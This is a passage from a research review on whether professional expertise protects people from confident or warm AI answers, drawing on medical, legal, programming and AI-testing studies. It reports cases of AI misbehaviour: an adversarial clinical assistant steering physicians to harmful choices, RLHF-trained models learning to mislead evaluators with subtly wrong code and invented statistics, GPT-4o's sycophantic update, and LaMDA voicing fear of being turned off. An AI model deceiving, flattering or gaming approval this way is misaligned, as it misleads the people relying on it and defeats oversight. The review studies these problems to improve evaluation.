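| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The adversarial assistant raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points after adjustment (confidence interval 43 to 51). Clinical experience did not clearly protect against this effect.

However, this comparison is with physicians who had a good assistant, not with physicians working alone. Some of the 58-point fall in correct decisions may reflect the loss of good advice, and physicians without any AI might have made the harmful choice more than 2% of the time. Correct decisions also fell by 11 points more than harmful ones rose, because some physicians chose an option that was neither correct nor the harmful target. They may have accepted only part of what the assistant argued for, as the sepsis physicians did with poor recommendations.

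Some physicians do seem to have resisted. If the 2,485 decisions were split evenly between the conditions, each physician made about 5.5 of them with the adversarial assistant. If each of those decisions had an independent 49% chance of harm, only about six of the 225 physicians would have avoided every harmful choice, but 35 did. Some physicians may have been much better than others at resisting, for reasons that experience doesn't explain. But decisions about the same patient are also linked, because a physician who gets the diagnosis right will more easily reject the wrong treatment. That alone would lead more physicians to avoid every harmful choice than independent chances would.

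The physicians rarely noticed the manipulation. Of the 190 who made harmful decisions with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual, and only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. Some may have had doubts they didn't report, but unreported doubts would not alert a hospital to a faulty system.

This contrasts with how doctors describe their own use of AI. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, 14 of whom stressed that the clinical decision remained theirs. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Only three acknowledged that AI output had ever strongly influenced them or come close to doing so, while four thought younger or less experienced doctors were especially easy to influence. The trainees may have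 been right about themselves, but the bias blind spot may affect them too, and most of the physicians whom the adversarial assistant misled would presumably have given an equally reassuring account.

The experiment included no lay people, so it cannot show whether expertise protects physicians. Physicians could be far more resistant than lay people and still make harmful decisions half the time. The experiment also provides little evidence about warmth. The same model probably sounded similar in both conditions, so its tone is unlikely to explain the difference between them, although a pleasant or assured manner might have made physicians more willing to follow either assistant's advice.

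### Fixed explanations and persuasive conversations

Xu and colleagues found no detectable harm when primary care physicians read wrong explanations of skin images, while the adversarial assistant misled neurocritical care physicians about half the time. The results may differ because the physicians in one experiment had less room to get worse, or because experts can resist a written explanation but not a conversation.

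| Experiment | Form of the wrong advice | Correct in the comparison condition | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Prediction, with or without a fixed explanation | 11.5%, working alone on all images | No detectable fall |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answer with cited passages | 52%, working alone on the same questions | 34% |
| Barrit and colleagues | Conversation | 83%, with an aligned assistant | 25% |

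The middle row is calculated from the published counts. The dermatology system was wrong in 92 decisions. Physicians got 48 of these right on their own and 31 after seeing its answer. In the table, wrong advice did more harm where physicians were more accurate without it. We would expect this even if they deferred equally in all three experiments, because more accurate physicians have more correct answers to lose.

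The experiments look more alike when we roughly estimate how often clinicians deferred to the AI. The skin-image results would fit physicians copying the AI in about 30% of cases. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned 35% of their right answers when the system was wrong. To raise harmful decisions from 2% to 49%, the adversarial assistant had to change about 48% of the decisions that would otherwise have been harmless. These figures are only roughly comparable, and the 30% is an assumption, but much of the apparent difference in resistance may come from which outcomes the researchers counted. Barrit and colleagues counted choices of the particular harmful option, while Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, which misses switches from one wrong answer to another.

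Task difficulty itself affects deference, which makes these results puzzling. Physicians had good reason to defer on the skin images, which they usually misdiagnosed when working alone. The neurocritical care physicians were working in their own field and should have known enough to recognize many of the harmful options, yet they seem to have deferred at least as much. Something about the conversational assistant probably made their knowledge protect them less than it normally would.

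Dialogue is a plausible cause. A physician who spots a weak point in a fixed explanation gets no reply, so her doubt can stand. In a conversation, she can raise the objection, and a fluent answer may persuade her to drop it even if it was justified. The decisions also came in sequence, so an early mistake could make a later one look reasonable. Once she has accepted a false diagnosis, a treatment that would seem wrong for the true one may be appropriate for the one she accepted.

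Selective evidence would also make wrong advice harder for an expert to resist. The explanations of skin images referred to features that physicians could look for in the photograph. In a complicated intensive care case, many findings bear on each decision, so an argument can mislead by emphasising some of them, even if every statement in it is true. Expertise is very useful for catching false statements but less useful for noticing omissions, because the physician has to review the whole case and not just the text on the screen. The dermatologists who accepted genuine but inconclusive passages as support faced a milder version of this problem.

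Barrit and colleagues compared two aims, not two formats, so their experiment can't show how much of the harm came from dialogue, selective evidence or the assistant's manner. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly in clinicians. Plainer wording would help protect physicians if they yielded because the assistant sounded sure of itself, but if they yielded to a persuasive, one-sided case, the same case in a flat tone would probably have misled most of them too.

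## Are lawyers and judges swayed by manner?

No published study seems to have asked lawyers and lay people to judge the same AI-written legal answers, or to have varied only the tone of an answer shown to legal professionals. Nobody can therefore say how much tone sways lawyers, or whether it sways them less than it sways their clients. The available evidence comes from lay people who read legal advice, lawyers who grade AI answers, and judges, whose duty is to set their feelings aside.

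### Lay readers and unlabelled advice

In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues showed British adults 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law. Each answer came from either ChatGPT or a lawyer who specialised in the field. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

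The 50 participants who did not know who had written each answer rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A preregistered repeat with 78 new participants found a smaller gap in the same direction (7.08 against 6.82). Another 50 participants saw a label naming each answer's author, and their ratings of the two did not differ significantly (7.42 for ChatGPT, 7.30 for the lawyers). The label may have raised the lawyers' ratings more than ChatGPT's, but the evidence for that is weak (p = .04).

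In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a majority of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on legal matters, but respondents generally trusted experts more. But an expert's answer is hard to recognise without a label. Schneiders and colleagues asked 110 further participants to guess who had written each answer. The participants ranked a lawyer's text as more lawyerly than one of ChatGPT's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

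ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so greater length can't explain ChatGPT's advantage, though it might have in the medical studies. ChatGPT's answers were also harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They add that lawyers tend to hedge, while language models often sound too sure.

One question was about a ticket the asker's father had received under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer who answered wrote "I presume" and worked out which Act the notice probably meant. ChatGPT repeated what looks like a garbled title and explained the offence as though a law of that name existed. A traffic lawyer would probably notice the problem at once, while a lay reader might find ChatGPT's answer more direct.

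Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the advice, so we don't know whether participants were wrong to prefer ChatGPT's. Only one lawyer wrote the human answers in each field, so participants may also have been reacting to the three lawyers' writing styles. The published examples are formal, with no compliments or sympathy, so if manner affected the ratings, it was probably through confidence cues rather than warmth.

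Warmth may matter more to people who are frightened. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who sought legal advice from AI, warns that people may trust AI more when they also rely on it emotionally, for example in cases of domestic violence. The study bases this concern on public posts and did not measure the effect. Its data also leave out people who relied on such advice privately.

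### What lawyers score when they grade AI answers

Lawyers can also prefer AI answers when they don't know who wrote them. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 American law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law. When they compared an AI answer with a professor's, they preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. They judged each answer as a whole, so tone may have played a part.

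The professors also flagged answers that might mislead or harm a student, which is closer to judging content. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* reports that they flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12% of human ones, while Stanford University (2026) says only that they flagged the AI answers "far less often". The AI answers may have been safer. But polished writing could also have made the professors less suspicious, and contract questions often have no agreed answer to check against. The students the answers were meant for would have made a natural lay comparison group.

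In other studies, lawyers scored several qualities separately. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers rated one OpenAI model above a Google model for factual accuracy (p = .034), completeness (p = .005) and clarity (p < .001). The evidence of a difference was strongest for clarity, so clearer writing may have raised the other two scores through a halo effect. It is equally possible that the OpenAI model was better in all three respects.

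Tone is sometimes part of the task. The legal advice task in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) required "professional, empathetic paragraphs", and the human expert scored below every AI model on it.

The best sign that lawyers can see past fluent writing comes from a qualifying examination in Poland. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an examining committee and GPT-4o both graded legal essays written by language models. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it still gave far higher marks than the committee did for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument. The committee found many legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o largely overlooked, and the paper describes GPT-4o's feedback as focused on surface features. The committee was evidently harder to impress than GPT-4o, but no lay people graded the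 essays, so we don't know whether they would have been too.

Researchers could get much closer to an answer by fixing the quality of each text in advance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, after an attorney with over 30 years of experience reviewed ways of creating realistic differences. Comparing lawyers' and clients' scores for warm and neutral versions of the work at each level would directly measure how much legal expertise protects against warmth.

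### Judges and sympathetic defendants

Judges are experts whose oath requires them to put aside their feelings about the parties. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) tested whether judges can do this. They gave 508 American judges the case of a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged visa into his genuine passport, and asked whether this counted as forging an identification document. Some judges read that a drug cartel had hired him to hunt down a thief, and others that he wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. His motive has no bearing on whether the act was forgery, but 60% of judges ruled against the cartel's man and 44% against the father.

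In a second case, 138 judges in New York and Canada decided whether a doctor's affidavit obtained after the defendant's arrest could excuse his possession of marijuana. They ruled for a 55-year-old accountant with bone cancer 84% of the time, and for an unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures 54% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because the fictional law protected patients with a "serious or debilitating" condition, and the younger man's doctor had said that his illness was not debilitating. Some judges may have ruled against him because they doubted that he qualified.

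Wistrich and colleagues also reported results by experience and specialisation.

| Judges | Ruled for the unsympathetic defendant | Ruled for the sympathetic defendant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery, newly appointed or elected | 33% | 46% | 13 points |
| Forgery, experienced | 44% | 60% | 16 points |
| Marijuana, New York criminal court | 38% | 81% | 43 points |
| Marijuana, Canadian criminal specialists | 74% | 76% | 2 points |
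| Marijuana, other Canadian judges | 65% | 100% | 35 points |

Experience on the bench gave no visible protection in the forgery case, although the 3-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Only 36 Canadian specialists answered, and although they seemed almost unaffected by sympathy, their apparent advantage over other Canadian judges could be due to chance. The New York judges also specialised in criminal cases, and the defendant's character made the largest difference to them.

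A more realistic experiment also found a large effect. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether a weak precedent favoured him. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges affirmed the lower court's decision differed by 45% (presumably percentage points) between the two defendants. With about 16 judges per defendant, the margin of error is up to 30 points either way, so the effect could be moderate or very large.

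Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, reported the opposite pattern for 91 students at elite American law schools, whose decisions followed the law and not their sympathies. If legal experience protected people from irrelevant feelings, the judges should have been less affected than the students. But the two groups may have understood the task differently, because students are used to exams that reward applying rules, while judges are used to deciding what happens to a person.

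The sympathy effect does not always appear. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found no evidence of it in a preregistered experiment in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. There is also evidence that legal expertise can protect judgment from cultural values. *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* compared 253 judges with 800 members of the public. The two groups were similarly divided over issues such as climate change, but when they interpreted statutes, only the public's answers followed their cultural values. Judges may have learned to set politics aside when interpreting statutes without learning to set aside pity for a defendant.

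### Sympathy for a litigant and trust in an adviser

None of these experiments tested trust in an adviser. A judge who feels for the father may want him to go free, but she doesn't think he knows more than she does about forgery law. A warm AI assistant usually gives its reader no reason to want a particular outcome. If its manner sways the reader, that is because it makes the assistant's claims seem more likely to be true or its answer seem better.

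Legal expertise should help more against an adviser's manner than against sympathy for a party. A lawyer can look up the statute and find that a friendly assistant has misread it. But knowing the statute doesn't make a judge less sympathetic to a sick child's father, and it may even help her find a respectable argument for ruling in his favor. Some judges would also defend allowing sympathy a little influence where the law is unclear, while nobody would defend believing a legal claim because it followed a compliment.

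GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that an evaluator who is unmoved by a litigant's misfortunes may still be a poor judge of polished text. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave it the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used with judges. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with the law students. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt it to decide more like a human judge, but failed. On a very different task in the Polish study, however, GPT-4o gave too much weight to the surface qualities of a legal essay.

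In Spamann and Klöhn's 2016 experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Anyone who read only those reasons would have concluded that the law had decided the case. Law firm reviewers who are asked to explain why they approved an AI draft may likewise give respectable reasons, whether or not the draft's tone influenced them.

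### Invented citations in court filings

Outside experiments, the most visible evidence about lawyers is that some have submitted AI-generated citations to cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about such material. According to Vaquill, a legal technology company, it listed 2,184 cases when he updated it on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated the count at 712 at the end of December 2025, so it has tripled in less than ten months.

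With some exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. It is therefore good evidence that people, including lawyers, show automation bias by submitting AI output to courts without adequate checking, even though courts can penalize them for it. In an Alabama case from April 2026, the court ordered a lawyer who had cited five invented cases to pay $17,200 and referred the matter to the bar.

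These failures are weak evidence of how well lawyers can detect errors. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist with a few minutes in a legal database and no deep knowledge of the subject. Most of the lawyers on Charlotin's list could presumably have found the error but didn't look.

The cases also don't show that tone was the cause. The entries describe the false citations and the penalties, but not how the AI system presented its answer, and there is no comparison with lawyers who received the same citations in a flatter style. A false citation with a case name, court and page number looks authoritative in any tone, and it looks the same as a genuine one. Some lawyers may also have trusted the product. Several entries name specialist legal tools, such as LexisNexis's, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which such tools hallucinated at rates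 of 17% to 33%. Other lawyers may have been too busy to check, whatever they thought of the answer.

The database can't show whether lawyers do worse than lay people either. Of the 50 newest entries in a copy from early May 2026, more than half concerned people who represented themselves and about a third concerned lawyers. To compare the groups, we would need to know how many documents each had prepared with AI. The failure rate for self-represented people would be more than three times the lawyers' rate if they had filed half as many such documents as lawyers, but only a little over half the lawyers' rate if they had filed three times as many.

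Courts also learn of an invented citation only when someone checks it, and opponents may not check the two groups' filings equally often. Lawyers who found and removed false citations in an AI draft before filing don't appear in the database.

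## Do programmers and trained AI testers see past a confident or friendly answer?

Programmers can often check an AI system's answer by running the code, an advantage few doctors or lawyers have. If the program crashes, they can see that something is wrong regardless of the chatbot's tone. But a program can run without crashing and still give wrong results, and much of what programmers read from AI systems is prose about code, which they can't run. People who test AI systems before release know how chatbots behave, so they might recognise a friendly manner as a product of training even when they know little about the subject of an answer.

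The studies below show how often programmers and testers miss errors, and some include the participants' own explanations. They don't directly measure whether expertise protects people from a confident or friendly tone, because none of them gave experts and lay people the same wrong answer in different tones.

### Polite, thorough and wrong

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) tested the early free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Eleven students and one software engineer then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones on up to eight of the questions. They had 20 minutes and could run code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow.

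Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. But ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so someone picking among its answers at random would have picked a wrong one about 62.5% of the time. With so few judgments, the difference could easily be chance. Participants did notice some difference in quality, rating the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, but they failed to recognise 39.34% of the incorrect answers.

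In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical and insightful and its solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Participants mentioned politeness more when explaining their preferences. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers. One said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Kabir and colleagues conclude that polite, articulate and comprehensive answers made participants less vigilant.

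That conclusion rests on participants' own reports, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. For example, the judges who favoured a sympathetic defendant never mentioned him in their written reasons. Comprehensiveness also depends partly on content. The researchers gave both answers the same fonts and formatting but didn't rewrite either one in another tone, so the experiment can't show how many errors participants would have caught in a blunter version.

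Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise for the errors they missed, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between expertise in a question's topic and overlooking an incorrect answer. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the study had only 12 participants and they rated their own familiarity. Participants also correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, so recognising the source evidently didn't stop them from missing its errors.

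### Professional programmers and plausible checks

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with more participants and more professionals. It recruited 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. They read short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result lacks a required property. They had to say whether the assertion matched what the function was supposed to do.

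The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned towards acceptance, much as people in lie-detection experiments do. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether their judgments were right or wrong.

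In one case, the function was meant to list the elements that two lists share, without repeats. Given one list containing 1, 1 and 2 and another containing 1 and 4, it correctly returned a single 1, but an incorrect assertion expected two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised the mistake, although 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The assertion had no tone, and it was persuasive because it looked like the right sort of check.

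Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in ordinary language. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than exact ones (p = .037), and they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment (p = .005). Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the loss of accuracy needs to be replicated. Like the verbal explanations of skin images that physicians read, the comments may have made experts more confident without helping them judge.

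Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. However, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for veterans, because the average participant was 27, most had between one and ten years of experience, and each judged only a handful of incorrect assertions.

In a smaller follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each, and made 11 mistakes in 50 judgments. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 judgments that relied at least partly on intuition, and in 4 of the other 38. Intuition may have caused the mistakes, or programmers may have turned to it on the assertions they found hardest. Either way, judging an assertion by whether it "sounds correct", as one of them put it, leaves more room for manner to influence the result than comparing it with the specification clause by clause.

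Although the experiment is recent, its assertions were written by older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The experiment also had no lay group for comparison. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested business users on explanations of AI-generated data analyses, but it gave them instructions and incentives to distrust the AI, so its results would not fill that gap. According to its review of earlier work, both novices and experts have difficulty detecting errors in AI-generated code.

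Programmers' stated trust may also not predict what they accept. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers reported the most trust in the AI reviewer that gave the fullest explanations, yet rejected more of its recommendations. Perhaps the explanations gave them something specific to disagree with. The study didn't test whether the rejected recommendations were wrong, so the engineers may have judged them more accurately or simply disagreed more often.

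### When training rewards approval

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to reject.

For programming, the researchers used a small coding model and ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python. The students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

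| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions about a text, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The training barely improved the proportion of correct programs. The students were no less careful with programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But many of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, whereas before training a wrong program typically failed the first one. The programs were also harder to read after training, which led the students to rely on the tests.

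The programs misled experienced students even though they contained no confident or friendly language. Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less skilled evaluators, and a senior engineer might have written harder tests. But expertise protects an evaluator only from errors she can detect. If a developer trained a model on senior engineers' approval, training could favour the errors that senior engineers miss. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead of the stand-in for approval, the model misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the gap between approval and correctness had made the original model misleading.

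Manner could matter more in the other two rows. The 35 evaluators there, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge an argument about a long passage. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence looked more authoritative. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" seemed to support it, although the model had made up the statistics. This is closer to a confidence cue, but adding figures changes an argument's content as well as its tone.

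The models were small even by the standards of 2024, so the exact percentages say little about current systems.

### Assertive wording and missed factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of the answers more deliberately. They told five models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or gave them no such instruction. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample to estimate the actual number of errors. The figures exclude refusals.

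| Instruction on manner | Answers marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Answers marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The researchers' figures are imprecise because they match only 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But even if the answers were equally accurate, that would not explain why the crowdworkers marked errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones.

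The right-hand column can't show whether experts see through assertive wording, because Hosking and colleagues used their own judgments as the standard of truth and so by definition missed nothing. They also took more care than people working through a paid task, and they knew what the study was about. To test whether experts resist such wording, they would have needed a separate group of specialists and an independent answer key.

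The instructions changed more than how confident the answers sounded. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertive answers could also be warmer. Llama 2 called sloe gin "classic, delicious, and versatile" when told to be assertive, and said it was delighted to guide the user. The crowdworkers may therefore have been responding to friendliness as well as certainty.

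Another result is closer to a pure halo effect. When the researchers showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although the instructions told them to judge accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of annotators could reduce this problem, but they didn't test such a group.

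### Do researchers vote less on style?

Public comparison sites offer another way to test whether expertise matters. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. If specialists discount presentation, features such as length and formatting should predict their votes less well than they predict the general public's.

Among general users, presentation predicts votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold type and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently correlated with winning votes on a French government site. Neither correlation proves bias, because bold type may make an answer easier to use and better models may use more varied words. *compar:IA* (2026), an earlier paper about the site, warns that voters may favour more confident or conversational answers even when the information is no better, but it doesn't measure how often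 they do.

The best source on experts is *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. The site started with 102 researchers and has since collected more than 20,000 votes. The number of citations in an answer predicted its chance of winning less strongly there than on Search Arena, a comparison site for chatbots that search the web. The coefficient was 0.039 on SciArena and 0.209 on Search Arena, so each extra unit of the citation measure multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.04 and 1.23 respectively. Length also seemed to matter less to the researchers.

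*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a later analysis of SciArena votes, found similar results. Longer answers were no more likely to win, and a large advantage in total citations made an answer about 3.5% less likely to win. Researchers favoured answers with more distinctive content, which suggests that they paid attention to substance.

Yet *OmniScientist* (2025) reports nearly the opposite from a similarly named platform, ScienceArena. On literature review tasks there, answers with more citations consistently did better, and sometimes beat answers with better analysis. The paper calls this a visual bias, meaning that evaluators take frequent citation as a sign of expertise. That may be too harsh, because a literature review with only five citations, as in one of its examples, is arguably a bad review. Counting references makes sense for a researcher who wants an overview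 of a field, but not for one who wants a concept explained.

The contrast between SciArena and Search Arena doesn't isolate the effect of expertise either. SciArena removes bold type, lists and similar formatting from every answer and gives both models the same 30 passages from the literature, so its voters have fewer surface differences to respond to. They also ask different questions from people searching the web. A fair comparison would have lay people vote on the same pairs of answers as the researchers.

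Even then, length and citations are different cues from warmth and confidence. A biologist might ignore a padded bibliography and still prefer the answer that sounds more confident, and none of these analyses measured whether that happens.

### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between its expert testers' impressions and its users' preferences when deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

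Experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to a new model before its release, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers reported that one updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But automated evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company later said that decision was wrong.

OpenAI trained the update in a way that resembles the experiment by Wen and colleagues. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. User approval thus helped shape the model and then made it seem ready.

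On this account, some experts sensed a problem that users' ratings did not show. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that experience with AI systems can help people resist an ingratiating manner. But OpenAI says that no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. They may have noticed that the model was gushing without seeing that it was also endorsing bad ideas.

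One case can show that this happens, but not how often. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, how many had none, or what they said about other releases. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. If testers had said most of those felt slightly off too, their remark about this one would mean little. OpenAI also wrote its account after the update had failed, when a vague doubt would have looked more prescient than it had at the time.

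The testers and users were also judging different things. OpenAI asked the testers whether the model's behaviour was helpful, respectful and in line with the company's stated values, while the users' ratings recorded whether they liked it. Users can enjoy flattery and still recognise it, so they might have noticed as much as the testers did if OpenAI had asked them whether the model was too eager to please.

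### An engineer who came to believe a chatbot

Blake Lemoine's case suggests that technical expertise does not always protect an evaluator. Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, had signed up to test whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, would produce discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022) reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that he asked it about religion, noticed that its replies mentioned its rights and personhood, and pursued the subject. He came to believe that it was sentient, telling the *Washington Post*, "I know a person when I talk to it."

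Lemoine had studied computer science, worked on AI and personalisation at Google, and helped develop an algorithm to reduce bias in machine learning systems. LaMDA's replies to him included strong sincerity cues, such as a supposedly first-time confession of "a very deep fear of being turned off". In a farewell message to colleagues, Lemoine called LaMDA "a sweet kid who just wants to help the world".

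Other experts disagreed with Lemoine's claim that the chatbot was sentient. Google executives examined his evidence and dismissed the claim. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, read an abridged version of his document and saw a computer program, not a person. AI researchers overwhelmingly thought Lemoine was wrong (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*). Google placed him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later fired him (Prater, 2022, *Google's AI chatbot*).

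The case shows that technical knowledge and a testing role don't guarantee protection, but it is no better than the GPT-4o case as evidence of how often they fail. Reporters covered Lemoine because his belief was unusual, and didn't cover the testers who talked to LaMDA and were unmoved. He also told the *Post* that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and only afterwards tried to support it with experiments. He may have been more open than most engineers to the idea of a mind in a machine, regardless of how LaMDA came across.

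Lemoine had also talked with LaMDA for months, whereas Mitchell read a transcript. If conversation is harder to resist than fixed text, as the experiment with the adversarial medical assistant hinted, the format might partly explain the difference between them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who dismissed Lemoine's claim, had talked with the chatbot too. He wrote in the *Economist* that he "felt the ground shift under my feet" and increasingly felt that he was talking to something intelligent. He evidently felt the pull of the conversation but did not accept Lemoine's conclusion, which might be how it feels to discount a cue.

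### The missing test of red-teamers

Red-teamers are people trained or hired to probe an AI system for failures. OpenAI uses them for models that may pose severe risks, while designers do its vibe checks. None of the studies above compares red-teamers with lay raters on answers that differ only in tone, which is the main gap in the evidence on whether trained testers are protected from being swayed by it.

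Red-teamers might resist warmth and confidence cues or be swayed by them. They see many polite, fluent failures, and may learn that a model's manner is a poor guide to its accuracy. They are also motivated to look for errors, which should encourage the careful reading associated with resistance to superficial cues in both persuasion models. But their skill lies largely in provoking failures. A red-teamer who can trick a model into giving dangerous chemical instructions may not be able to tell whether the instructions would work, and could judge them by how confident they sound.

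Suspicion could also be mistaken for protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lay raters reject 50% of wrong answers in neutral wording and 40% in warm wording, while red-teamers reject 80% and 70%. Warm wording lowers both groups' rejection rates by ten points, so the red-teamers have no protection from it, although they catch far more errors. If they also reject 40% of correct answers and the lay raters only 10%, much of their apparent skill is just a tendency to reject answers, right or wrong. An experiment would therefore need both correct and wrong answers, each in warm and neutral wording.

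AI developers could check their testers' judgment without running an experiment. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good. If its testers recorded a verdict on every model before seeing the user data, OpenAI could later count how many of their warnings were justified and how many problems they missed.

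## Does protection extend beyond the evaluator's own field?

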